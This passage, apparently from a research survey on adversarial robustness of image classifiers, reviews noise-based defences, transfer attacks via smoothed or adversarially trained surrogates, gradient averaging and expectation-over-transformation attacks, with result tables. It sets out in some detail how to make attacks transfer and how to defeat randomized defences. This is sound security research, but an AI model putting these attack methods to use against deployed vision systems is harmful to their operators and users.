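| 20 | 27.4% | 27.9% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

This extra success requires only a small increase in perturbation size. In the targeted attack on MNIST, raising the confidence from 0 to 5 made the average perturbation only 20% longer (from 1.59 to 1.91 in the l2 norm) but reduced accuracy from 66.3% to zero. In the untargeted attack on MNIST, raising the confidence from 0 to 20 made the average perturbation about 4% longer.

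This would be expected if small weight noise shifts the decision boundary slightly. An example right at the boundary can easily end up back on the correct side, but one a little past it stays misclassified. Such a shift may also explain why Dziedzic and Krishnan saw no benefit from weight noise of the same strength. In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) describe the same weakness in an earlier defence that takes a vote over copies of the image with random noise. That defence withstood low-confidence Carlini–Wagner examples but failed once the attacker raised the confidence slightly.

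Zhou and colleagues also trained pools of networks from different random starting weights. The attacker built adversarial examples on one network, and the defender classified them with another, chosen at random. With a pool of ten, accuracy under the targeted attack at confidence 5 was 78.9% on CIFAR-10 and 92.4% on MNIST, compared with 8.9% and 0.0% for the noisy copies. Separately trained networks differ from each other much more than a network does from a slightly noisy copy of itself.

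The paper's result for voting among several noisy copies of a model is harder to trust. On MNIST, a single copy classified 0.0% of the targeted examples correctly at confidence 5, while a vote among 50 copies classified 58.0% correctly. A majority vote cannot recover a label that almost no voter chooses, so the voting copies must have differed from those tested alone. Perhaps the noise built up from one copy to the next, which would also explain why larger groups did worse against some of the weaker attacks.

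The other result uses PGD with an l∞ budget. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, the noisy copy scored 77.5% under the targeted attack and the original network 43.5%. The attack was evidently weak. An undefended network should score close to zero in this test, as Stalder and colleagues' network did with the same budget, and the PGD perturbations were about three times as long as the Carlini–Wagner ones that cut the noisy copy to 8.9%. The 34-point gap is therefore poor evidence of how much the noise would help against a better attack.

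### Stronger surrogates

An ordinary network may be a poor surrogate for a noise-defended target. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested adversarial examples from several sources against their own noise defence and against TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between a network's predictions on clean and attacked images. Examples from Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model did the most damage to both defences.

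Their defence, stability training with noise, changes both training and prediction. During training, the loss includes a penalty for giving different predictions on an image and a noisy copy of it:

loss = ordinary loss + γ · D(f(x), f(x + noise))

where D is the cross-entropy between the two sets of predicted probabilities and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At test time, the model is a smoothed classifier. For the attacks, Li and colleagues used σ = 0.7 on MNIST and σ = 100/255, or about 0.39, on CIFAR-10.

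They tested the defence with PGD and Carlini–Wagner examples, both transferred and white-box, and plotted accuracy against perturbation size. Overall, the noise defence did slightly worse than TRADES against small perturbations and better against larger ones. Their explanation is that noise always reduces accuracy somewhat, and this loss outweighs the benefit when the attack is weak. If so, a test at a single perturbation size could favour either method, depending on the size chosen.

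Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model was much more vulnerable to adversarial examples from a network trained the same way than to examples from an ordinary one. A model trained with noise could likewise be more vulnerable to examples from another model trained with noise. Zantedeschi, Zhou, Li and their colleagues did not test this, since none of them transferred examples between two separately trained Gaussian-noise models.

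In the closest experiment, Ge and colleagues trained networks with random spiking rather than Gaussian noise. Random spiking replaces the outputs of some units after the first convolutional layer with values drawn uniformly from the layer's current range. At test time, they averaged the predictions of ten runs with fresh noise. They assumed the attacker knows the architecture, the defence and the training data but not the final weights, and can therefore train surrogates with the same defence.

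Ge and colleagues argue that if a defence works better against this attacker than against a white-box one, the extra protection must come from randomness in training. The attacker can reduce this advantage by training many surrogates and looking for examples that fool all of them. They compared three strategies:

1. Run the Carlini–Wagner attack on one surrogate.
2. Attack eight surrogates together by adding up their losses.
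3. Do the same, then keep only the examples that also fool at least five of seven further surrogates.

At the same perturbation length, examples made by attacking eight surrogates transferred much better than those made by attacking one, and filtering the examples improved transfer further. These results are averages over nine training schemes, including ordinary training. Fooling all eight surrogates required longer perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average length rose by about half, from 0.17 to 0.25 for ordinary networks and from 0.32 to 0.49 for networks with random spiking.

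Random spiking still resisted these attacks better than most alternatives, especially when combined with adversarial training. The results for MagNet, another defence in the comparison, show why surrogates should use the same defence as the target. MagNet rejects images that look unlike its training data and uses a second network to clean up the rest. It often resisted examples made against other defences but was vulnerable to those made against MagNet itself.

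### A smoothed classifier in the 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues included a smoothed classifier among the targets in their benchmark of transfer attacks. The attacks' l∞ budget of 16/255 is far outside the classifier's certified radius, so any resistance it shows goes beyond what the certificate guarantees.

The other defended targets in the table are an adversarially trained network, DiffPure, and HGD, which uses a trained denoiser to clean images before classifying them. VGG-16 has no defence. The attack success rates in the table include errors on clean images.

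| Attack | VGG-16 | Smoothed classifier | Adversarial training | DiffPure | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 36.5% | 26.2% | 39.7% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Meta-Transfer Attack | 89.8% | 26.4% | 40.4% | 14.5% | 48.9% |
| Learned perturbation generator | 99.8% | 29.4% | 41.1% | 26.0% | 97.3% |
| Shuffled and rotated image blocks | 96.8% | 33.2% | 44.8% | 32.4% | 84.7% |
| Gradient Relevance Attack | 84.6% | 43.1% | 49.7% | 41.3% | 73.6% |
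| Random transformations and perturbations (OPS) | 98.8% | 69.4% | 60.9% | 88.9% | 98.1% |
| Distribution Relevant Attack | 96.8% | 85.7% | 70.8% | 75.3% | 93.2% |

Several attacks that almost always fool VGG-16 barely affect the smoothed classifier. The learned generator, for example, succeeded 99.8% of the time on VGG-16 but 29.4% of the time on the smoothed classifier, only about three points more than iterated FGSM. HGD, by contrast, resisted iterated FGSM very well but failed almost completely against the generator.

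The more successful attacks on the smoothed classifier rely less on the surrogate's gradient at one exact point. The Gradient Relevance Attack averages gradients over several points near the current image. OPS averages over random transformations and perturbations. The Distribution Relevant Attack first fine-tunes the surrogate, an ordinary network, so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images, and it raised the success rate against the smoothed classifier to 85.7%.

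Using more ordinary surrogates helped much less. Iterated FGSM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next, succeeded against the smoothed classifier 27.4% of the time with a single ResNet-50 surrogate. Attacking four ordinary convolutional networks together raised this to only 31.4%. The same change raised success on an undefended vision transformer from 14.5% to 32.2%. The four surrogates probably share fine patterns that the smoothed classifier has learned to ignore.

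The shape of the perturbation also affects transfer. One attack in the benchmark is momentum FGSM with the gradient blurred at each step, which favours broad changes over fine ones. On VGG-16, momentum FGSM succeeded 57.9% of the time with or without the blur. On the smoothed classifier, the blur raised success from 27.4% to 32.5%, and on DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3%. Both defences add Gaussian noise, which hides fine patterns better than broad ones, so a broad perturbation should be more likely to survive. On the adversarially trained network, which adds no noise, success rose only from 40.6% to 41.7%.

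VGG-16 is also an imperfect comparison, because undefended networks differ greatly in how easily adversarial examples made on ResNet-50 fool them. The Gradient Relevance Attack succeeded 46.3% of the time against the undefended vision transformer and 43.1% against the smoothed classifier. A fairer comparison would use the same architecture with and without smoothing.

### How many of the errors came from the attack

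The smoothed classifier's 26.2% error rate under iterated FGSM probably consists almost entirely of images it would have misclassified without an attack. Wang and colleagues' tables do not give its clean error. However, the Meta-Transfer Attack was far more effective than iterated FGSM on VGG-16 (89.8% compared with 36.5%), yet it produced nearly the same error rate on the smoothed classifier (26.4%), as did single-step FGSM (26.8%). The simplest explanation is that the smoothed classifier's clean error is about 26%.

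This estimate is plausible for a smoothed model. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50 misclassified a third of clean ImageNet images even at σ = 0.25. The benchmark's images seem easier than average, since HGD got only 1.4% wrong under one of the weaker attacks.

If the attack leaves existing errors uncorrected, the success rate on images the target originally classified correctly is

corrected success = (s − e) / (1 − e)

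where s is the reported success rate and e is the clean error. The next table applies this to the smoothed classifier with e = 26%, and with e = 20% to show how much the estimate matters.

| Attack | Reported | Corrected, e = 26% | Corrected, e = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 26.2% | 0.3% | 8% |
| Learned perturbation generator | 29.4% | 5% | 12% |
| Gradient Relevance Attack | 43.1% | 23% | 29% |
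| OPS | 69.4% | 59% | 62% |
| Distribution Relevant Attack | 85.7% | 81% | 82% |

Correcting for clean error matters most for weak attacks, where nearly all of the reported success may be errors the model would make without an attack. The correction hardly changes the results for the strongest attacks.

Counting only the images that a model originally classified correctly can reverse the ranking of two defences. Under the Gradient Relevance Attack, the adversarially trained network had a higher error rate than the smoothed classifier, 49.7% compared with 43.1%. But the adversarially trained network's error rate was already about 39% under the weakest attacks. If we take that as its error rate on clean images, the attack fooled it on about 18% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared with 23% for the smoothed classifier. The better choice depends on whether the defender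 cares about total accuracy, which was higher for the smoothed classifier, or about how often an attacker can change a correct answer.

Targeted attacks succeed only when the target model predicts one particular wrong class, so ordinary mistakes rarely count as successes. In the benchmark's targeted tests, all but one of the attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time on the smoothed classifier. One of these, which learns which image transformations to combine, succeeded 80.5% of the time on VGG-16 and 0.0% on the smoothed classifier. We would expect such low rates on the smoothed classifier if most of its errors under weak untargeted attacks were ordinary mistakes.

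The exception was OPS, which made the smoothed classifier choose the intended class 36.3% of the time, compared with 19.7% for VGG-16. OPS randomly alters the image while computing the perturbation, which may produce changes that remain effective under the defender's noise but are less effective against an ordinary network.

### What a fair transfer test should report

The most important figure is the target's accuracy on the same images before the attack, because it lets readers separate the accuracy lost to the attack from that lost to the defence. Neither Zantedeschi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues include it in their transfer tables. The test should also include an undefended network with the target's architecture and training data, because some networks resist transferred examples without any defence.

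Defences need to be tested at more than one perturbation size, because Carlini–Wagner examples at zero confidence can make almost any change to a network look like a good defence, as the results with noisy weights show. Ge and colleagues ran the attack at several confidence settings and grouped the examples by their actual l2 length, because the same setting can produce perturbations of different lengths on different models. They also tuned the defences to have similar clean accuracy before comparing them.

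The surrogates should include:

- an ordinary network, for comparison with earlier work;
- an adversarially trained network, which gave Li and colleagues their strongest transferred examples;
- separately trained networks with the target's own defence and noise level, attacked one at a time and together.

For a model that adds noise at test time, a report should give the noise level, the number of noisy copies per prediction and the variation between runs. It should also list a smoothed classifier's abstentions separately, because counting them as errors raises the attack success rate even if the attack never produces a wrong label.

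Finally, Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as image files before testing them, because a real attacker usually has to submit a file. Saving rounds each value to one of 256 levels, which matters most for minimal perturbations. In Zhou and colleagues' untargeted tests on CIFAR-10, the perturbations in the zero-confidence examples averaged 0.163 in l2 length, or about three-quarters of one level per pixel value. Rounding alone could undo some of these examples, so researchers who skip it may credit the noise with stopping attacks that rounding would have stopped anyway.

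## Examples computed on noise-smoothed models

Adding noise to the target model usually stops some transferred examples, but adding it to the surrogate tends to produce examples that fool more models. An attacker can smooth a surrogate by averaging an ordinary network's gradients over noisy copies of the image, or can choose a network that training has made smooth. Researchers have directly measured the effect of averaging, but the evidence on networks made smooth by training comes mostly from adversarial training, not noise training.

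### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

Iterated FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient at a single point. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) replaces that gradient with an average over m noisy copies of the current image:

G = (1/m) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, x + ξᵢ, y), with each ξᵢ drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ

The rest of the attack stays the same. For large m, G is the gradient of the average loss over the noise, so the attack searches for an image that stays misclassified when noise is added. The hope is that a perturbation that works despite noise will also work on a different network.

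The averaging acts as a filter. Yun and colleagues proved that the averaged gradient changes more slowly as σ grows, and a short calculation shows what disappears. If the loss rises and falls along some direction like a wave of length λ, averaging over the noise multiplies the wave's height by

exp(−2π²σ²/λ²).

Averaging over Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 shrinks a wave of length 0.1 to 0.7% of its height, while a wave of length 0.5 keeps 82%. If the short waves are mostly accidents of one network's training and the long ones reflect patterns that many networks learn, the averaged gradient should give a direction that fools more of those networks.

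A toy model estimates the possible gain. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, and the surrogate's individual part is unrelated from one noisy copy to the next. Averaging over 30 copies then makes that part √30 times shorter. This raises the alignment from 0.141, the average between an ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16, to 0.34. Using 50 copies gives 0.35, and no number of copies gives more than 0.375, because the attacker cannot average away the target's individual part. If the target's gradient were as smooth as the surrogate's 30-copy average, the alignment would be 0.83. Real gains should be smaller, since the individual part probably changes only partly from copy to copy.

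### Measured gains from averaging

Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021) used a slightly different average in *Direction-Aggregated Attack for Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They took the sign of each noisy copy's gradient and then added the signs, so every copy had equal weight at each pixel. They attacked an Inception-v3 surrogate with an l∞ budget of 16/255, using 30 copies at σ = 0.05. All the tested models classified the 1,000 clean ImageNet images correctly, so the success rates include no errors that the models already made on clean images.

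The table averages their results over three ordinary targets and three adversarially trained ones.

| Attack | Ordinary targets | With averaging | Adversarially trained targets | With averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 25.4% | 44.2% | 8.3% | 15.1% |
| Iterated FGSM | 18.2% | 39.2% | 4.1% | 19.5% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 36.8% | 77.1% | 10.7% | 35.8% |

Averaging roughly doubled attack success on ordinary targets. With iterated FGSM, it raised success on adversarially trained targets nearly fivefold, as one might expect if those targets are smoother and have fewer peculiarities of their own.

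Averaging left the iterated attack's success rate on the surrogate, Inception-v3, almost unchanged (99.9% without it and 99.8% with it), so fooling the surrogate more often does not explain why the attack transferred better. For single-step FGSM, averaging raised success on the surrogate from 67.1% to 87.6%. Even for a white-box attacker, the gradient at the clean image can be a poor predictor of a long step's result.

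Huang and colleagues also compared the perturbations that an attack produced on four surrogates. Averaging generally made the perturbations more similar, which is fairly direct evidence that it removes directions specific to one network. With single-step FGSM, averaging barely increased the similarity but still improved transfer, so similarity does not explain the whole gain.

Success rose quickly up to about 30 noisy copies and then levelled off. It also rose steeply with σ before flattening. Huang and colleagues warn that very strong noise can by itself change the surrogate's prediction and misdirect the attack. Uniform noise of up to 0.08 per pixel (standard deviation about 0.046) worked as well as Gaussian noise.

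Averaging also helped in stronger attacks. In one that attacked four surrogates together and randomly resized and shifted the image, it raised success on the adversarially trained targets from 79.5% to 94.6%. Those targets were trained on adversarial examples made on other networks. This is a weaker defence than training on PGD examples, and Mądry and colleagues point out that a white-box PGD attack reliably fools networks that use it.

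Without the inner sign, Huang and colleagues' attack follows the gradient of a model averaged over Gaussian noise. It is therefore close to an attack on a smoothed classifier, although a smoothed classifier counts predicted labels while the attack averages losses. An attacker can build such a surrogate from any ordinary network without training. This takes 30 times as many gradient computations, which the attacker can do in advance.

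Yun and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much noise adds to other image changes. An attack that used Inception-v3 as the surrogate and resized, shifted and darkened the image fooled 11 other ImageNet networks 81.8% of the time on average. With Gaussian noise added, the success rate was slightly below the 88.9% achieved by combining six kinds of image change, so noise may have added up to 7 points. The noisy version also used 165 altered copies per step instead of 5, but Yun and colleagues found that extra copies alone barely helped the standard attacks.

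The gradient's direction changed less from step to step in the noisy version than in any other attack compared. Steadier gradients generally went with better transfer, but the noisy version did not transfer best, so other properties of the attack evidently matter too.

### Surrogates with a little robustness

Training can also smooth a surrogate. In 2021, Springer and colleagues described a "little robustness" effect, in which networks trained to resist very small perturbations are better surrogates than ordinary networks, but lose this advantage as the perturbations used in training get larger. Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where attack success first rose and then fell as the training perturbations grew.

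The size of the benefit depends on the target and the attack budget. Each cell below gives attack success with an ordinary surrogate, then with an adversarially trained one. The surrogate was a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNette.

| l∞ attack budget | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 target | CIFAR-10, DenseNet-121 target | ImageNette, VGG-16 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 42.3%, 50.3% | 70.7%, 65.3% | 11.2%, 14.7% |
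| 8/255 | 71.4%, 82.7% | 93.0%, 92.2% | 28.7%, 52.1% |
| 16/255 | 90.6%, 95.8% | 98.6%, 98.6% | 61.7%, 96.5% |

On ImageNette, the adversarially trained surrogate was slightly better at 4/255 but far better at 16/255. Against DenseNet-121, which ordinary examples already fooled easily, this surrogate was worse at the smallest budget and no better at the largest.

Zhang and colleagues explain the curve as a trade-off between smoothness and alignment. Near a minimum of the loss, the worst perturbation of l2 length ε raises the loss by about ½ε² times the largest curvature, so adversarial training reduces that curvature. In their measurements, smoothness improved rapidly at small training budgets and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets kept falling. They attribute this fall to the training images, which look less like natural images as the budget grows.

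Smoothness and alignment together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in success between surrogates on CIFAR-10, and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. These are correlations, and Zhang and colleagues did not change one property while holding the other fixed. But smoothness alone clearly isn't enough to make a better surrogate. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss. The resulting networks were less smooth than those trained with a penalty on the input gradient, yet they were usually better surrogates on CIFAR-10, though usually worse on ImageNette.

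### Does adversarial training help or hinder transfer?

*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) concluded that adversarial examples computed on adversarially trained models transfer better than those computed on ordinary models. Mądry and colleagues had concluded in 2017 that stronger adversarial training reduces transfer, but the two results conflict less than they appear to.

Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 architectures on ImageNet, then chose four small ones as surrogates and eight large ones as targets. They used each in both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attack averages gradients along a path from a black image to the current one and adds momentum. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to make examples on one network and tested them on another, with the networks differing only in width, training and random starting weights. The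 table shows each target's accuracy before and after the attack. The figures for Mądry and colleagues are for their wide networks, and those for Awad and colleagues are averages.

| Surrogate | Target | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Awad and colleagues, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.2% → 0.0% | 78.3% → 32.9% |
| Ordinary | Adversarially trained | 87.3% → 86.0% | 64.3% → 48.1% |
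| Adversarially trained | Ordinary | 95.2% → 79.7% | 78.3% → 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | Adversarially trained | 87.3% → 64.2% | 64.3% → 13.2% |

In both experiments, adversarially trained targets resisted examples computed on ordinary surrogates well, but resisted those computed on adversarially trained surrogates much less well. Against ordinary targets, switching to an adversarially trained surrogate made the attack far weaker in Mądry and colleagues' test but slightly stronger in Awad and colleagues'.

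The most likely reason is the size of the attack compared with the perturbations used in training. Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked at 8/255, and their attack left the surrogate 50% accurate. Examples that fail to fool the surrogate seldom fool other models. Awad and colleagues trained at 2/255 and attacked at 16/255. One of their surrogates, a DenseNet-121, had only 8.1% accuracy under PGD at 5/255, so its robustness would have done little to hinder an attack at 16/255. The attacker benefits from the smoother gradients and can use a larger perturbation than it needs to fool the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues' ImageNette results are consistent with this explanation, since the advantage was much larger at 8/255 and 16/255 than at 4/255.

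The choice of architectures probably contributed too. Two ordinary networks of the same design share many fine patterns, and in Mądry and colleagues' test, examples from the ordinary surrogate reduced the target's accuracy to zero. Awad and colleagues saw a milder effect within architecture families. Examples from an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while those from the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it only to 12.0%. The same reversal occurred within the EfficientNet family and between vision transformers.

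The datasets and attacks also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much each factor matters. But "strong training reduces transfer" is fair only when the attack is no larger than the perturbations the surrogate was trained on.

The 13.2% figure is also hard to interpret on its own, because adversarially trained targets start with lower accuracy. Examples computed on adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by about 51 or 52 percentage points. Relative to their starting accuracy, though, the adversarially trained targets lost more, about 80% compared with 66% for ordinary ones.

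### What to expect from a noise-trained surrogate

None of the surrogates in these three comparisons was trained with Gaussian noise alone, so extending the results to noise training is an inference, and the evidence from related methods is mixed. The next table gives Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for adversarial examples computed on ResNet-18 surrogates and tested on an ordinary VGG-16, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

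| Training of the surrogate | Gradient alignment | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Adversarial | 0.139 | 82.7% |
| Penalty on the gradient of the loss | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| Penalty on the gradients of the class scores | 0.185 | 91.3% |
| Cutout, small patches | not listed separately | 71.9% |
| Cutout, large patches | not listed separately | 53.1% |

Noise-trained networks may be good surrogates, mainly because noise training with small σ acts much like a gradient penalty, and both gradient penalties in the table raised transfer success by about 20 points. Cutout, the augmentation most like noise, gives the most reason for doubt, because it didn't help at low strength and reduced success at high strength.

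The strength of the noise probably determines which effect is larger. Noise raises the average loss by σ²/2 times the sum of the curvatures, while adversarial training penalises ε²/2 times the largest curvature. In the most curved direction, noise of standard deviation σ therefore acts roughly like adversarial training with an l2 budget of the same size. Training with moderate noise also makes a network only slightly robust, and adversarially trained surrogates work best at that level of robustness. Very strong noise should lower alignment, because the training images no longer resemble natural ones.

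Noise-trained networks also resemble adversarially trained ones in their gradients. Awad and colleagues found that an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied more on feather texture and background. Kaur and colleagues saw object-like gradients in a noise-trained network. Perturbations that disrupt whole objects should affect many models, but the comparison between the two kinds of network rests on a few example images.

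The inference would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could train one architecture at several noise levels, attack each version at several budgets, and count how many of the resulting examples fool ordinary and noise-trained targets.

### Publishing a noise-defended model

If noise training smooths a model's gradients, adversarial examples computed on its published weights may transfer to other models more often than those computed on an ordinary network. The defence can therefore protect the model it is applied to while making other models easier to attack. Both are possible because distance to the decision boundary matters when a model is the target, while smoothness matters when it is the surrogate.

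Noise-trained weights probably add modest risk for ordinary targets, because attackers can already average gradients on any public network or train a surrogate with a gradient penalty. Researchers have measured the benefits of both methods, but not yet those of noise-trained weights.

Adversarial examples may transfer better between models that share a defence. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on a VGG-16 with fairly strong adversarial training, examples computed on an ordinary surrogate fooled the model 22.5% of the time, and examples computed on a surrogate with the same training fooled it 69.6% of the time. If noise-trained models share weaknesses in the same way, publishing one would give attackers a better surrogate for the rest. Keeping the weights private would offer limited protection, because an attacker who knows the defence can train a similar model.

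Awad and colleagues recommend that robustness evaluations also measure how well a model's adversarial examples transfer to other models. For a noise-defended model, that would mean attacking it with perturbations much larger than those it resists, then testing the resulting examples on ordinary networks and on separately trained networks with the same noise.

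## Attackers who allow for the noise

Random noise at test time can make an attack fail even if the decision boundary has not moved. PGD follows the model's gradient, and a model that draws fresh noise for every prediction gives a different gradient each time. If the random part of the gradient is much larger than the constant part, the attack makes little progress and the model looks robust. An attacker who knows about the noise can reduce its effect by averaging the gradient over many draws.

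### Expectation over transformation

An attack that uses expectation over transformation looks for a perturbation δ that raises the average loss over the defence's noise η, instead of the loss for one draw:

maximise over δ within the budget: E_η [ L(θ, x + δ + η, y) ]

At each PGD step, the attacker averages the gradient over m draws of the noise and follows the mean, as in the attacks that average a surrogate's gradients. The method works equally well if the defender randomises the weights or activations, or randomly resizes the image.

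The sampling error in the mean gradient falls as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many draws. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, which makes the attack fairly tolerant of error. Suppose that a pixel's average gradient is one-fifth as large as the standard deviation of the noise in it. The attacker then gets the sign right this often:

| Draws per step | Correct sign |
|---|---|
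| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 98% |

Even a 58% chance of moving a pixel the right way may be enough if the attack takes many small steps, because the steps average out some of the noise. Over 100 steps with one noise draw each, the pixel moves the right way about 58 times and the wrong way about 42 times. With steps of 1/255, the average net movement is 16/255, twice the attacker's budget of 8/255.

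*Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that evaluations have typically used 10 to 30 draws of the noise. It argues that the attacker needs enough draws to approximate the defended model's average output accurately. With too few, the defence looks better than it is.

### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design deprives an attacker of useful gradients. The cause can be randomness, an operation with no usable derivative, such as rounding, or a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes during backpropagation.

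"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

One of the six, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some activations to zero. Its designers had tested it only against single-step attacks. When Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten draws, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at an l∞ budget of 0.031. The table gives some other results, and one from Popovic and colleagues for weight noise with a learned scale.

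| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Best of several image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Adversarial training with learned weight noise | ImageNet, 100 classes | 70.3% | 62.7% |

The 32.8% counts only images that the model originally classified correctly. The designers of that defence considered an attack over many more random patterns but dismissed it as computationally impossible. The network in the last row scored 65.4% with adversarial training alone, slightly more than the noisy version scored under the adaptive attack.

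Most later randomised defences have also fared badly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke another set of them and concluded that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for using it. There are exceptions. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-evaluated a defence that applies several random image transformations and found no robustness on ImageNette but substantial robustness on CIFAR-10. Ordinary AutoAttack was a poor test of this defence because it accepts an image that the model misclassifies once, which may happen by chance. AutoAttack's random mode averages gradients over 20 draws.

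**Purification.** PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers thought nobody could attack the whole system, because the gradient vanishes as it passes back through so many steps. Athalye and colleagues ran the purifier normally on the forward pass, then computed the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged. This approximation is reasonable because a purifier is supposed to change the image very little. Against this attack, adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network gave no further robustness. A similar attack on Defense-GAN, which purifies MNIST digits with a different generative model, succeeded only 45% of the time.

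DiffPure is harder to test because it combines randomness with a long computation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that PGD with averaged gradients was a stronger attack on diffusion purifiers than AutoAttack, which earlier evaluations had relied on. High accuracy for DiffPure under AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

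A model trained with noise but run without it can also have misleading gradients. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed clean logit pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. The method adds Gaussian noise to clean training images, pairs them at random, and penalises differences between the class scores of each pair. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach and colleagues (2018) found that it made adversarial examples harder for PGD to find without making the model robust. Using more steps, better step sizes and many random starting points helped PGD find them. Averaging gradients would not help, because the finished model is not random.

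This result means that a noise-trained model needs to be tested with a well-tuned attack even if its predictions involve no randomness. Plain noise training may not have the same fault, because it doesn't include the penalty on score differences.

### Training a model to ignore the noise

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argued that a randomised defence hinders an attacker only if its noise changes the model's outputs, which also causes mistakes on clean images. Defenders usually fix those mistakes by training the model on noisy images. But once the model gives the same answer whatever the noise, the noise no longer makes it harder to attack.

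They proved this for a one-dimensional problem. The label y is +1 or −1, the input x is Gaussian with mean y and standard deviation 1, and the classifier predicts the sign of x. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to cancel the shift, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining randomness. The table gives the results of their formulas for σ = 1 and an attacker who can move x by 0.5.

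| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The third column shows robustness as Gao and colleagues measured it. It rises when the defender adds noise and returns to its starting value as accuracy recovers. But the last column shows that the noisy classifiers got fewer attacked inputs right than the original did. They looked more robust only because this measure leaves out inputs they got wrong even before the attack.

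The example depends partly on the noise having a mean of 1. With zero-mean noise, the original threshold would already be the best, so the defender would start at the third row and retraining would change nothing.

Gao and colleagues tested whether attackers need to average gradients over several random draws. They attacked five published defences that others had broken with averaged gradients, using one draw per step and more or smaller steps where needed. The attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. Breaking random resizing and padding took 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the original attack. Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector failed against 96.1% of attacks that used 4,000 steps with one draw each.

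Averaging did help against strong Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, they attacked Cohen and colleagues' smoothed networks, aiming for a chosen wrong class with an l∞ perturbation of at most 8/255. At σ = 0.5, an attack with 100 steps, each averaging gradients over ten noise draws, succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. Both attacks used 1,000 gradient computations per image.

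To test the dilemma, they compared a ResNet-34, which scored 96.9% on clean ImageNette images, before and after fine-tuning on noisy ones. The defended model took a majority vote over 500 noisy copies of each image. Before fine-tuning, targeted attacks almost never worked at σ = 0.3 or above. Fine-tuning restored much of the accuracy lost to the noise but made the attacks far more successful. When up to six random image transformations replaced the noise, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy above 90% and attack success to nearly 100%.

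Part of the early resistance was probably because the noise confused the model. A network that cannot recognise images in strong noise is also hard to steer towards a particular wrong answer, but this kind of robustness is not useful as a defence.

The argument is convincing for defences that only make the attacker's search harder. It does not apply to a certificate, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and fine-tuning strengthens the certificate instead. If fine-tuning raises the share of noisy copies that the base model labels correctly from 60% to 90% at σ = 0.5, the certified radius grows from 0.13 to 0.64. The model's answers vary less, which makes gradients easier to follow, but no attack within the radius can succeed however good its gradients are.

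The vote can also move the boundary, though not in the one-dimensional example, because the boundary there is a single point. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, point out that smoothing pushes a boundary outward where it curves away from the image. In one ImageNet example, they followed an adversarial direction from a photograph and found the smoothed model's boundary about 4 farther away in l2 distance than the ordinary ResNet-50's. Such a shift would also protect against transferred examples, which do not depend on the target's gradients.

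### An attacker who can try again

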